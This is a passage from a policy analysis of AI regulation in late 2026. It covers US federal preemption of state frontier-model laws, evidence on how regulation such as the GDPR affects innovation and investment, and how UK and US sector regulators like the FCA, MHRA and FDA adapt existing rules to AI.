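President Trump then issued Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. It directed the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list state laws it considered "onerous" (Lennett, *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation*, 2026). Under the order, states with laws on that list could also lose some federal broadband money. Attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia objected (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion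 Draft*, 2026).

An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration needs help from the courts or Congress. The task force won its first case in April 2026. Elon Musk's xAI had sued to stop the Colorado AI Act, and Colorado's attorney general agreed to pause enforcement the day the Justice Department joined the case. Three days later, a court blocked enforcement (Jung 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). Colorado's legislators then advanced a narrower replacement.

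The case is a poor guide to how SB 53 would fare. Colorado's law dealt with discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending, not with frontier development, and the state gave up enforcement almost immediately. But according to Just Security, state safety laws for frontier developers are among the main laws the White House wants to preempt.

In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". It wanted Congress to preempt state AI laws that impose undue burdens, but to leave states their general consumer and child protection laws. It opposed creating a new federal body to regulate AI and preferred existing regulators and industry-led standards.

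### The FRONTIER Act and Senator Cantwell's framework

The main federal bill on frontier models is the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced with four other House members on 23 July 2026. It grew out of the Great American AI Act, a draft they had published in June that would have blocked state laws on the development of AI models for three years. Obernolte's office (2026) presented the new bill as a uniform national standard that would prevent a patchwork of state laws.

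The bill uses the states' compute threshold and much of their definition of catastrophic risk, but it is stricter. A company would count as a large developer if it had spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years and had more than $50 million in revenue. This would cover a heavily funded start-up that fell below the states' $500 million revenue threshold. Large developers would need yearly audits, and a new Commerce Department official would set minimum requirements for their frameworks, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day.

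The largest developers would also have to hire a licensed independent organisation to judge whether their safeguards were adequate. This goes further than the Illinois audits, which check only compliance. If a model presented an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend its development or use, at first for up to 45 days.

In exchange, Section 9 would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. The summary lists SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 as the section's targets. But *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) does not define "new", so a state could argue that a duty it enacted in 2025 is not new. States would keep general laws that do not target AI developers, so California could probably still bring a case like its suit against OpenAI.

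The bill went to two House committees the day it was introduced. In September, Obernolte was hoping for a November hearing and a December vote on a combined package (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Instead, the sponsors began to disagree. On 19 November, Trahan published a summary of a revised version that would preempt only weaker state laws. By 1 December, Obernolte had not accepted the changes, and Trahan was considering going ahead without him (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

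The November elections gave Democrats control of both chambers from January. Any bill that has not passed by then lapses and must be reintroduced, so H.R. 9925 is very unlikely to become law in its original form. Trahan's version has better prospects in the House, but it would still need the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published a separate framework on 7 October. Under it, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would write safety standards for models capable of catastrophic harm. Government and independent experts would test those models continuously, and auditors would check that developers met the standards before release. Developers would also have to report incidents such as losing control of an autonomous agent, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance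 Framework for Frontier AI*.

In December 2026 this outline had not yet become a bill. None of its six parts deals with preemption, although Cantwell has supported a uniform federal standard. The omission is important because Cantwell may chair the committee from January.

### Would preemption leave a gap?

The best case for preemption is that a state's decision can burden people who live elsewhere. A developer normally offers the same model throughout the country, so a rule made in Sacramento also affects users in Texas, who have no vote in California. In *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”*, Thierer (2025) told Congress on behalf of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, that one or two large states could set policy for the whole nation this way. Other states could not try a lighter approach, because companies would follow the strictest rule everywhere.

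Thierer added that state officials lack the technical expertise and classified intelligence available to federal ones. This point is strong for biological weapons and cyberattacks, where the most useful evidence may be secret. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) argues that a federal framework could benefit consumers and industry, but only if it preempts state law, because patchworks of state laws have proved costly and confusing for other digital technologies.

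CCIA estimates that preempting state AI laws would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035, almost all of it from extra tax revenue that it expects faster AI adoption to bring. The estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions and covers state AI laws in general, so it is very weak evidence about three laws that apply to a handful of developers.

Thierer also pointed out that Congress has preempted state rules on aviation, railways, food and drugs. But in aviation and drugs, federal agencies approve products before companies can sell them, so these examples support replacing state rules with federal ones, not just removing them. Thierer would let NIST and its AI centre oversee frontier safety, but treated new federal duties on developers as something Congress could consider, not as a condition of preemption.

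Without such duties, blocking the state laws would leave developers subject mainly to voluntary arrangements and general law. CSIS notes that a federal order in June 2026 created only a voluntary system for giving the government early access to models. The government also used its export control powers that month to restrict two Anthropic models, but such interventions do not require companies to publish a safety framework or report incidents. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican who wants a national standard, opposed the 2025 moratorium because Congress had not yet passed protections to replace the state ones, according to the Center for American Progress.

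Even a good federal standard might not justify very broad preemption. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the June draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but judged that it would do more harm than good as written because it displaced so many state laws. The FRONTIER Act narrowed the preemption to subjects that the bill regulates, which addresses much of this objection. Timing is still a problem because the Commerce Department would have 180 days to write the minimum requirements for frameworks, and Section 9 does not delay preemption until they are written.

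Trahan's revision would prevent a gap by making the federal rules a minimum that states could add to. Companies would still face different rules in different states, which they wanted Congress to end. Making the federal rules a maximum would give companies one set of rules, but only Congress could fix them if they proved too weak. The original FRONTIER Act would let officials raise its coverage thresholds, which frees developers from duties, but not lower them to cover a smaller developer with a dangerous model.

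## How regulation slows innovation, and what has been measured

A frontier-model law can slow innovation even if it repeats nothing in earlier laws. Developers have to pay for the work it requires, and much of that work costs the same whatever the developer's size. They may have to delay a product, or drop it because it is unclear whether the law allows it. Some founders may never start a company, and some investors may invest in another country instead. Evidence for one of these effects is not evidence for the others, although people on both sides of the debate often treat it that way.

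### Fixed costs and small firms

Suppose that complying with a law costs $2 million a year, enough for a few lawyers, a few testers and an outside audit. For a company with $20 million in revenue, that is 10% of revenue and perhaps more than its entire profit. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, it is 0.004%. The larger company might have somewhat more work to do, but not in proportion to its revenue, which is 2,500 times as large.

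A revenue threshold removes most of this disadvantage. Under the $500 million threshold in the American state laws, the company with $20 million would not need a safety framework, and the smallest company that needed one would spend 0.4% of its revenue on it. The drawback is that a company would take on the whole $2 million expense as it grew from $499 million to $501 million.

A compute threshold protects small firms less reliably. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that training a model with 10^26 operations costs about $100 million. A start-up could raise that from investors while earning $20 million from customers. A law with only a compute threshold would cover it, and $2 million in compliance costs would again take 10% of its revenue. That percentage exaggerates the harm, because investors fund most of the company's spending. A fairer measure is the 2% that compliance would add to the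 cost of one training run.

### What the AI Act might cost a developer

There are few real estimates of compliance costs for frontier models. The most detailed is The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), which estimated the cost of complying with the European Parliament's draft, the strictest version then under negotiation. The Future Society, a non-profit that wanted stricter rules, assumed that a developer would add five people on San Francisco salaries to test each model. Testing would take them three months for a model trained with 10^24 operations and more than five months for one trained with 10^26.

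| Training compute | Internal testing | Outside evaluation | Documents and quality management | Total | Share of investment in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | €363,000 | €101,000 | €360,000 | €0.8 million | 1.34% |
| 10^25 | €483,000 | €138,000 | €360,000 | €1.0 million | 0.42% |
| 10^26 | €644,000 | €410,000 | €360,000 | €1.4 million | 0.07% |

The last column depends heavily on what counts as investment. The Future Society included the cost of buying all the chips and other hardware, plus a year's salaries, which came to €234 million for a model at 10^25 operations. Heim and Koessler estimated that renting the chips for a run of that size would cost $7 million. Compliance would cost about a seventh as much as the rental, or about 2% of the rental and salaries combined. For a developer that rents its chips, compliance would therefore be a much larger share of spending than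 the table shows.

The estimate also leaves out some duties in the final Act, such as reporting serious incidents and protecting the model against theft. It counts the testers' salaries but not the sales a developer would lose if testing delayed the model's release. Even if the true cost were ten times as high, it would be about €14 million for a model trained with 10^26 operations, or 0.7% of the investment. Compliance costs alone are unlikely to slow the largest developers much.

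Some academic papers cite much larger percentages. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) repeats estimates that the AI Act could cost up to €400,000 for some systems and add as much as 17% to development costs. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) traces the 17% to a 2021 study by Laurer and colleagues. The Act had no rules for general-purpose models at that point, so the figure cannot measure what those rules cost a frontier developer. A €400,000 bill could ruin a small company selling recruitment software but would be trivial for OpenAI or Google.

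All of these figures are forecasts. There appears to be no comparable public estimate for the three American state laws, or any record of what developers have spent on them. The first measured costs may come from Illinois, where large developers will have to pay for audits from 2028.

### Later releases in Europe

Researchers have better data on delays. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Of these, 11% reached the EU later than the United States or not at all. The figure for Britain was 7%.

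The researchers found 68 cases this way and tentatively attributed 56 of them mainly to regulation. Nine had other main causes, such as a shortage of computing power or missing language support. The regulatory obstacle was usually data protection law, especially its restrictions on training with personal data. In the EU, that law is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018.

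GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed any release. This is only partly reassuring, because the Act's duties on general-purpose models applied for only the last ten months of the study, and the Commission could not yet enforce them. The researchers warned that enforcement might create new barriers, according to *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe* (Figueiredo, 2026).

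The delays rarely affected the most capable models. Britain never waited for the model at the top of Epoch AI's capability index. The EU waited 71 days for the web version of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus while that model led the index, but European software companies could build on it from the day of the American launch. In the first five months of 2026, none of the four companies delayed or withheld a publicly released model in either market.

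Meta delayed or withheld about 26% of its releases in the EU, far more than the average for the four companies. All four faced the same laws, so a company's products and its willingness to take legal risks must matter too. GovAI had to infer the causes from public sources, and a company may blame a regulator rather than admit that a product is not ready. The count treats a minor update the same as a flagship model, and it leaves out anything a developer abandoned everywhere.

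Consumer products have often arrived later than the models behind them. The launch dates in the table come from Euronews (2025), except for Siri AI's, which comes from ITPro's *Apple launches 'privacy-first' AI upgrade to Siri*.

| Product | American launch | EU launch | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's AI Overviews | May 2024 | March 2025 | 10 months |
| Apple Intelligence | October 2024 | March–April 2025 | 5–6 months |
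| OpenAI's Sora | December 2024 | February 2025 | 2 months |
| Apple's Siri AI | September 2026 | Not launched by mid-October 2026 | Unknown |

Meta's chatbots in WhatsApp, Messenger and Instagram took 18 months to reach the EU, and the company released its Llama 4 models everywhere except Europe, according to TechRepublic's *EU AI Rules Delay Tech Rollouts*.

The delayed EU release of Siri AI, an assistant that can read what is on a phone's screen and act on it, shows how hard it is to tell whether a law or a company is responsible for a delay. Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law that requires it to let rival products work with its own. It wanted an exemption of at least 18 months while it built a safe way for other assistants to connect. The European Commission refused, and its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, called the decision to withhold the product "Apple's and Apple's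 only", according to PhoneArena's *The Siri AI debacle on your iPhone is Apple's fault*. ABC News' *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout* (2026) described the same dispute.

British users did get Siri AI in September. Britain's data protection law is broadly similar to the EU's, so data protection was probably not the main obstacle. Neither side cited the AI Act's rules for frontier models as the reason.

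*Regulating the tech sector in the AI era* (2026), from the American business radio programme Marketplace, reported that by October Meta's Muse and OpenAI's assistant, dots, were also largely missing from the EU. It linked their absence to EU laws on data protection, interoperability and AI as a group. Both products came out after the Commission gained its enforcement powers in August, so GovAI's finding about the AI Act may already need revising, but nobody has yet separated the Act's effect from that of the other laws.

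A late launch in one region can do harm even though it does not slow invention, since the product already exists. *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2018) cites research by Miller and Tucker on American privacy laws that slowed hospitals' adoption of electronic medical records. Miller and Tucker estimated that a 10% increase in adoption could prevent 16 infant deaths for every 100,000 births. CEPA, an American think tank, quoted Věra Jourová, the European commissioner who led work on the GDPR, as accepting that some products might arrive up to six months late if the delay ensured that they benefited people, but whether such a delay is worthwhile depends on the product.

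A frontier-model law could also delay a model's launch in every market at once if it required developers to finish testing before any release. Under The Future Society's assumptions, a model trained with 10^26 operations would need over five months of extra internal testing. A developer that started this testing only after training might release a model that its rivals had already overtaken. But developers can test early versions while training continues, and the American state laws set no waiting period, so the actual delay should be much shorter, though there is no good measurement of it.

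### Unclear rules

Comparing Britain with the EU comes close to an experiment on legal uncertainty, because their data protection rules have similar wording. GovAI found fewer delays in Britain and attributed the difference to more aggressive enforcement in the EU and to European regulators taking longer to explain how the rules applied to language models. Delays became less common over time, perhaps because regulators provided that guidance. But companies were also gaining experience of compliance and had stronger reasons to sell everywhere, so clearer rules may explain only part of the decline.

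Small firms have described the same problem. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 650 German app developers in October 2019, about 17 months after the GDPR took effect. When listing difficulties in complying, 85% cited administrative burdens and 36% a lack of knowledge about the details. One in seven had removed an app from the market because of the new requirements and costs. One respondent had withdrawn several small apps to reduce risk, citing the "uncertain as well as non-transparent legal situation". The survey missed developers who had already given up, so it may understate the effect.

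A frontier developer has more lawyers and can ask the regulator directly, but it also has more money at stake in each decision. Legislators can make the uncertainty worse by changing their minds. *EU Dependence on U.S. Technology* (2026), from the Spanish research foundation Funcas, argued that announcing strict AI rules and then delaying them would reduce the EU's credibility without giving its companies the scale or capital they lack.

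### New apps after the GDPR

Janßen and colleagues also estimated how regulation affects new entrants. They tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store each quarter from July 2016 to October 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared in the quarters around the GDPR's start, and the number of new apps each quarter fell by 47.2%.

The researchers also found that the number of new apps reaching 100,000 installations fell by 40%, which suggests that some of the lost apps would have become popular. Developers evidently cannot predict very well which apps will succeed, so a rule that deters doubtful projects also deters some that would have succeeded. Using a model of how people choose between apps, the researchers estimated that the benefit to consumers would eventually fall by 32%.

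The figure for disappearing apps is the weaker part of the study. In a reply, researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) pointed out that Google was removing outdated and low-quality apps from its store at the time. The store lost more than 116,000 apps on a single day in March, almost two months before the GDPR took effect. The number of apps in Apple's store, where the GDPR applied equally, stayed constant between the first and second quarters of 2018.

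Janßen and colleagues looked for a comparison group but found none. In the year after the GDPR took effect, 42.1% of apps by EU developers disappeared, but in six countries outside the EU the share ranged from 37.7% to 50%. The GDPR may have changed the app market worldwide, or something else may have been responsible. The apps that disappeared accounted for only about 3% of usage.

The number of new apps in Apple's store also halved by late 2018, which makes it harder to attribute the fall to Google. But without a comparison group, a slowdown in the whole app market could still explain part of it. The GDPR did have some of its intended effect. The share of new apps that asked for at least one sensitive permission, such as access to the user's location or contacts, fell from roughly 50% before the GDPR to about 44% afterwards, although part of that fall continued an earlier trend.

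These results have very little bearing on companies that train frontier models. Before the GDPR, about 200,000 new apps entered the Play Store every quarter, many of them with almost no revenue. Pistillo and Villalobos counted fewer than ten developers in early 2025 that had trained a model with more than 1.5 × 10^25 operations. A new entrant must first raise money for chips, and a company that can raise $100 million is unlikely to give up over a compliance bill of €1 million. The study is more relevant to an economy-wide AI law, which would cover thousands of small businesses that build products on other companies' models.

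### Investment that goes elsewhere

Jia, Jin and Wagman studied venture capital, the money investors put into young companies in return for a share of them. They compared how it changed in the EU after the GDPR took effect with how it changed in the United States over the same period. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the influence of a boom or slump that affects both places equally.

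Their first version, from November 2018, found 17.6% fewer weekly deals in the EU relative to the United States, but it had only about four months of data from after the GDPR took effect. The published version covered January 2014 to April 2019 and found a relative fall of 26.1% in monthly deals, according to INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021). The fall was 30.3% for companies up to three years old and about 31% for those that relied heavily on data. It was larger in the first six months than in the next six. The researchers suggested that uncertainty about what counted as compliance had made some investors reluctant.

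This design is stronger than a simple before-and-after comparison, but it can overstate the loss if investors move their money from one group to the other. If ten deals moved from Berlin to Boston, the gap between the EU and the United States would widen by twenty, even though the EU had lost only ten. This is less of a concern because the researchers found a similar effect when they compared the EU with the rest of the world, excluding the United States. They could not observe what the missing companies would have invented, and some of those companies might have depended on practices that the GDPR was meant to stop.

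A later study, *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jin, Leccese and colleagues, 2025), suggests that foreign investors did pull back. It compared industries that depend heavily on data with other industries in both Europe and the United States, before and after the GDPR. In the data-heavy European industries, funding rounds with American but no EU investors fell by 19.2% in relative terms. American investors also led fewer rounds, so European founders may have lost experienced backers as well as money.

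There seems to be no equivalent study of the AI Act, and the available figures would make one difficult. *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?* (2026) found that very large deals made up about 73% of the value of AI investment worldwide, so one company's decision can greatly change a country's total. In 2025, IT infrastructure seemed to take 65% of European venture capital for AI, but its share in EU member states alone was 28%. The paper found that investment in those states had not recovered above its 2021 level. The data cannot show whether this is because of the AI Act, which the Commission proposed in 2021, or because a worldwide boom in venture capital peaked that year.

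The GDPR covers almost every start-up that handles Europeans' personal data. A frontier-model law covers hardly any start-ups directly, so investors have much less reason to avoid the whole sector. They might still worry about a company about to cross the law's threshold.

### Firms that stop short of a threshold

French employment law shows how a threshold can itself discourage companies from growing. A company that reaches 50 employees must set up a health and safety committee and a works council with a budget of at least 0.3% of its payroll, and take on other duties. *The impact of regulation on innovation* (Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, 2023) used this threshold to study how regulation affects patenting.

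Aghion and colleagues found that companies with just under 50 employees were noticeably less likely to innovate. Large companies might differ from small ones for many reasons, so the economists also examined how companies responded when foreign demand for their exports rose. Companies normally innovated more, but the response was much weaker among those with just under 50 employees, apparently because growth would bring them under the extra rules. From these patterns and a model of the French economy, the economists estimated that the rules had the same effect as a tax of about 2.6% on profits and reduced innovation across the economy by 5.7%.

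The dip below 50 employees is an observation, but the 5.7% estimate depends on the economic model's assumptions. The harm was limited to incremental patents, because a company that expected to cross the threshold had good reason to attempt something ambitious and grow well past 50 employees.

Neither percentage applies to frontier developers, but the incentive to stay below a threshold might. It would be weak around a revenue threshold of $500 million. A company that turned away $20 million in sales to save $2 million in compliance costs would lose money unless its profit on those sales was below 10%. Stopping a training run just short of 10^26 operations, or using a method that the count omits, is much cheaper. *Red Teaming AI Policy* calls this "avoision", meaning that a company obeys the letter of a law while escaping its purpose. Avoision might also encourage research into efficient training,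 which would help innovation but make the law less effective.

### Can regulation help innovation?

Supporters of regulation say it can also help innovation, for example by increasing trust. A hospital might adopt an AI model sooner if it knew that the developer had to test it. The Future Society argued that weak guarantees about general-purpose models could discourage European businesses from building on them. This is plausible, but like a trade group's estimate of lost growth, it is a forecast by an interested party. A proper test would compare adoption by similar businesses with and without the law, and no study appears to have done this for a frontier-model law.

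The claim that legal certainty helps innovation has somewhat better support. GovAI's comparison of Britain and the EU suggests that companies release products sooner when regulators explain the rules. This supports giving good guidance on whatever law exists, but it does not show that adding a law helps. A frontier-model law would increase certainty only if it settled questions developers now face, such as which tests a court would consider reasonable.

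A law can also keep careful developers from being at a disadvantage. A company that spends two months testing a model loses customers to a rival that skips the tests, unless the law requires both to test. The clause about less careful rivals in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework suggests that this competitive pressure exists. It is still unknown whether equal rules would produce more innovation or only safer, slower innovation.

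The economist Michael Porter has argued that strict rules, particularly environmental ones, can push companies to invent better products. But a 1997 study by Jaffe and Palmer, cited by Jia and colleagues, found little relationship between what American industries spent on compliance and how many patents they applied for. In the app market, the GDPR pushed developers towards less intrusive designs, but after adjusting for the existing trend, Janßen and colleagues found that the share of apps asking for sensitive permissions fell by only 2.3 percentage points.

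Some regulation seems to increase innovation. Acharya, Baghai and Subramanian, cited by Aghion and colleagues, found that American states saw more innovation after they made it harder to dismiss workers. One explanation is that employees put more effort into new ideas if their employer cannot use the threat of dismissal to take all the gains. Other studies found that employment laws harmed innovation, but they disagree about whether the harm was to radical or incremental inventions. Confident forecasts that frontier-model laws will help or hinder innovation deserve suspicion, because the results are this mixed even for rules that governments have had for decades.

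### Do large developers want rules that keep rivals out?

Critics of AI regulation often accuse the leading developers of attempting regulatory capture by seeking rules that only they can afford to follow. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, added to this suspicion in May 2023 when he recommended to a US Senate committee that a government agency license the most capable models.

An established company could plausibly support a law because it would burden smaller rivals. Jia and colleagues cite a theoretical model by Krasteva and co-authors in which rising compliance costs for small firms cause more innovation to take place inside established ones. In Jia and colleagues' own data, the youngest companies lost the most deals. But a company might also support a law because it fears the technology or wants careless rivals to follow the same rules. Outsiders can rarely tell these motives apart,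 so it is more useful to ask who would bear the cost of a particular rule.

Requiring every developer to have a licence would protect incumbents, because a new company would have to pay for the application and wait for approval before earning anything. The American state laws instead place their heaviest duties on the largest companies and exempt most new entrants. A law meant to keep start-ups out would have a much lower threshold than SB 53's. Bommasani and colleagues had similarly suggested that a threshold based on computing costs could address worries about competition by limiting regulation to expensive models.

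Incumbents can still gain an advantage over each other. A transparency rule requires little new work from a company that already publishes a safety framework, such as Anthropic, which proposed such a rule, and more from a large rival that has to write its first. A rule could also favour one way of releasing models. If developers had to monitor a model or withdraw it after release, a company that sells access through its own servers could comply fairly easily, but one that lets anyone download its model, as Meta has done with Llama, could not recall the copies. Exempting every small firm would not solve this problem, and small firms that rely on downloadable models would also lose out.

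The large developers do not lobby as a single bloc, as Meta's refusal to sign the EU's code showed. They may also capture a law by making it too weak. They can then say they are already regulated, which may persuade legislators that nothing more is needed. A weak law would do little harm to smaller rivals, but it would protect the public less than it appears to.

If frontier-model laws keep rivals out, fewer companies should reach the frontier in the years after the laws take effect than would have without them. So few companies are at the frontier that two or three arrivals or failures could hide this effect completely.

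## How sector regulators adapt existing rules to AI

Sector regulators can do a lot about AI without a new law. When a bank uses a language model, the financial regulator already has duties to enforce on the bank, supervisors who know it, and the power to stop it from selling a product. The regulator still has to work out how those duties apply to software that may behave differently after every update.

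A regulator can start by explaining how its existing rules apply to AI. A rule against misleading customers covers a chatbot as well as a leaflet, and guidance with examples saves companies from guessing what the regulator will accept. Supervisors can also demand test results, question the managers responsible and order changes. If a product needs approval before sale, the regulator can attach conditions, such as limiting which patients doctors may use it for. It can also run a trial with a small number of real customers before deciding what to expect of other companies.

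None of this gives regulators authority over companies outside their field, and a regulator can waive a legal requirement only if the law allows it. UK ministers and US legislators both concluded that regulators needed new statutory powers to adapt old rules to AI, although leaving AI to regulators had appealed partly because it avoided new statutes.

### Britain's letters to 19 regulators

On 28 January 2026 the British science and business secretaries asked regulators to publish plans for AI by May (Kendall and Kyle, 2026, *How will regulators enable safe AI-powered innovation*). They suggested guidance on how existing rules apply, approval processes suited to products that are updated after approval, and anonymised or synthetic data sets for developers. They also suggested a regulatory sandbox (a supervised, time-limited trial) wherever uncertainty about the rules was holding companies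 back.

DSIT and DBT's *How will regulators support safe AI-powered innovation* (2026) lists the 19 recipients, which include the financial and medicines regulators, Ofsted, which inspects schools, and Ofwat, which oversees water companies. The list omits the Equality and Human Rights Commission, which enforces discrimination law. It also omits Ofcom, although ministers cite the Online Safety Act, which Ofcom enforces, as an existing law that covers AI.

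Each regulator must also report every year on how its approach has "enabled innovation and growth driven by AI". The template covers metrics, lessons learned and barriers to remove, but not how many harmful products the regulator found or stopped, so a regulator could submit an excellent report while missing most of the harm in its sector.

Sarah Breeden and Sam Woods replied on 1 April for the Bank of England and the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks and insurers. Regulation Tomorrow's *BoE and the PRA's response to HMT, DSIT and DBT on AI* (2026) notes that ministers had asked them for the same plan and yearly reports. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, published its plan on 29 May. It promised more certainty about the rules, and better standards, for AI, automated decisions and biometric technology such as facial recognition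 (ICO, 2026). It also planned further work in 2026–27 on whether consumers can trust new AI products.

The Regulatory Innovation Office, launched by the government in 2024, pays for some of this experimentation. Baroness Lloyd told the Lords in June that it runs two funds for pilots, sandboxes and new routes to approval, according to Parallel Parliament. Her example was an AI tool that helps the medicines regulator analyse how proposed drugs might interact with others in heart patients. The tool should speed up the regulator's work, but it does nothing to regulate AI.

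Ministers have given broadly the same reasons for this system since 2023. In June Baroness Lloyd added that sector regulators understand the risks to consumers and the balance between established companies and new entrants in their markets. In July, after a change of prime minister, the government still preferred "context-specific regulation", because AI that helps to discover a drug raises different issues from AI that saves a teacher time. It promised to legislate if it found gaps. Osborne Clarke, a law firm, pointed out that the King's Speech in May, which set out the government's bills for the session, contained no plans to regulate AI further.

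### The FCA and a bank's investment assistant

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how British financial firms treat their customers, has gone furthest with this approach. It told the prime minister that it would avoid extra rules for AI and rely on its existing ones. BCLP's *AI regulation in financial services* (2025) describes these rules as technology-neutral and focused on outcomes. The most important is the Consumer Duty, which since 2023 has required firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. Another set of rules makes named senior managers personally accountable for their parts of the business.

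A bank that wants an AI assistant to suggest investments might offer "targeted support", in which a firm makes suggestions to a group of customers in similar circumstances, such as people with large cash savings, without giving each of them full personal advice. Some firms are testing AI for targeted support in AI Live Testing, an FCA programme for AI products that are nearly ready to launch. Firms at an earlier stage can use a separate programme, the Supercharged Sandbox.

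The bank would have had to apply between 19 January and 24 March 2026, according to the FCA's *FS25/5* (2025). The FCA (2026) chose eight firms for this second group, including Barclays, UBS and the credit-scoring company Experian, and they began testing in April. Retail Banker International (2026) reported that the trials take place in the live market with real customers. Advai, a London company that tests AI systems, helps each firm work out how to manage the risks and monitor its product.

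When a bank launches an AI assistant, it has to satisfy itself, and its supervisors if they ask, that customers get good outcomes. The FCA does not license the model. In October 2026 the FCA explained what it expects in a publication with 20 short case studies. According to National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* (2026), good practice includes identifying what customers need before designing the product, testing it on different kinds of customer and explaining its limitations. One firm had used AI to reword its replies to complaints, and tested the new wording on a sample of consumers before adopting it. Other firms had assumed that their AI's output was clear.

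Six months later, the bank's supplier might replace the underlying model. The bank would not have to apply to the FCA again, but it would still have to meet the Consumer Duty, so it should repeat its tests and check that its monitoring still works. The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026) reported that some firms had failed to adapt their monitoring as their systems changed. The FCA also expects firms to keep a fallback and to know how far they depend on a single model.

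Because these rules don't cover the model itself, a firm can release a better assistant the week it is ready. But if an update makes the assistant worse, the FCA may find out only after customers have put their savings into unsuitable products.

It is too early to say how well the testing works, since the FCA will not publish its evaluation until early 2027. The FCA had all the powers it needed, but it evidently still fell behind the technology, and its guidance could have come sooner. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee concluded that the financial regulators were not doing enough about AI, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. The FCA agreed in March to publish examples and did so in October. By then 86% of firms were using AI, according to a survey by the FCA and the Bank of England.

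Those powers also do not cover everyone who influences investors. Four in five less experienced investors aged 18 to 40 have used AI to help them invest, often by asking a general-purpose chatbot. Only 40% of consumers realise that they have no recourse if they act on a chatbot's advice and lose money. The FCA has called on AI providers to add clear disclaimers. After Sheldon Mills led a review of AI in retail finance for its board, the FCA also committed to reviewing the boundary of what it regulates, according to A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* (2026).

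### The AI Airlock and a radiology report

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medical devices in Britain, including software that helps to diagnose or treat patients. Its AI Airlock, which opened in 2024, is a sandbox for products that existing device rules do not fit well. A company needed a novel product that might benefit NHS patients and a regulatory problem that was ready to test in order to enter. The MHRA chose five technologies for the pilot in December 2024 and seven for a second phase in 2025.

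One of the first five came from Philips, which makes hospital scanners. After examining a scan, a radiologist writes detailed findings and then a short conclusion, called the impression, which busy doctors often read first. The Philips software uses a language model to draft the impression from the findings.

Medical device rules require a manufacturer to show that its product performs as intended. This is fairly simple for software that measures a tumour, because the manufacturer can compare its measurements with known ones. It is harder for software that writes summaries of scans, since two good radiologists would word the same conclusion differently. The software might also leave out a small nodule or mention one that isn't there. A radiologist checks each draft, but may check less carefully after reading many accurate ones.

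In the Airlock, the company and the MHRA work out together what evidence would settle such questions. They can do so in workshops, by computer testing or in a real clinical setting. The MHRA learns where its guidance is inadequate, and the company learns what it will probably have to prove.

At the end, Philips would still have to go through the ordinary process before it could sell the product. Under that process, the manufacturer of any device above the lowest risk class needs a certificate from an approved body, an independent organisation that the MHRA oversees. If Philips later replaced the language model, it would have to decide whether the change was significant. If it was, the approved body would have to assess the change before the new version went on sale.

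The Airlock can make the first application easier, but it doesn't solve the problem of updates. No one appears to have publicly measured whether products that went through it reached patients sooner, or were safer, than similar ones that did not. Some changes will need Parliament's approval. In September 2026 ministers proposed amendments to a Health Bill that would support reform of the MHRA and the future development of a licensing system for devices, according to Healthcare Today's *MHRA regulatory reform amendments tabled* (2026).

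### The FDA's change plans and an intensive-care alarm

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has dealt with updates more directly. A manufacturer normally needs a new FDA review for any change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. This rule suits a hip implant, whose design may stay the same for years, but is a poor fit for machine learning, where a company that collects more data can often improve its model several times a year. The company would have to either apply repeatedly or leave hospitals with the older, worse version.

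A predetermined change control plan lets the FDA approve some future changes in advance. The manufacturer submits the plan with its original application. The plan must describe the changes the manufacturer expects to make, set out how it will collect data, retrain the model and test each new version, and assess the benefits and risks of the changes. In February 2020 the FDA authorised the first cardiac ultrasound software that uses AI to guide the person holding the probe, and the manufacturer had included such a plan.

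The FDA illustrated the idea in a 2019 discussion paper with a hypothetical alarm for intensive-care patients. The software analyses heart signals, blood pressure and blood oxygen, and alerts staff when a patient starts to become unstable. In the plan, the manufacturer says it expects to reduce false alarms by retraining the model on data from more hospitals.

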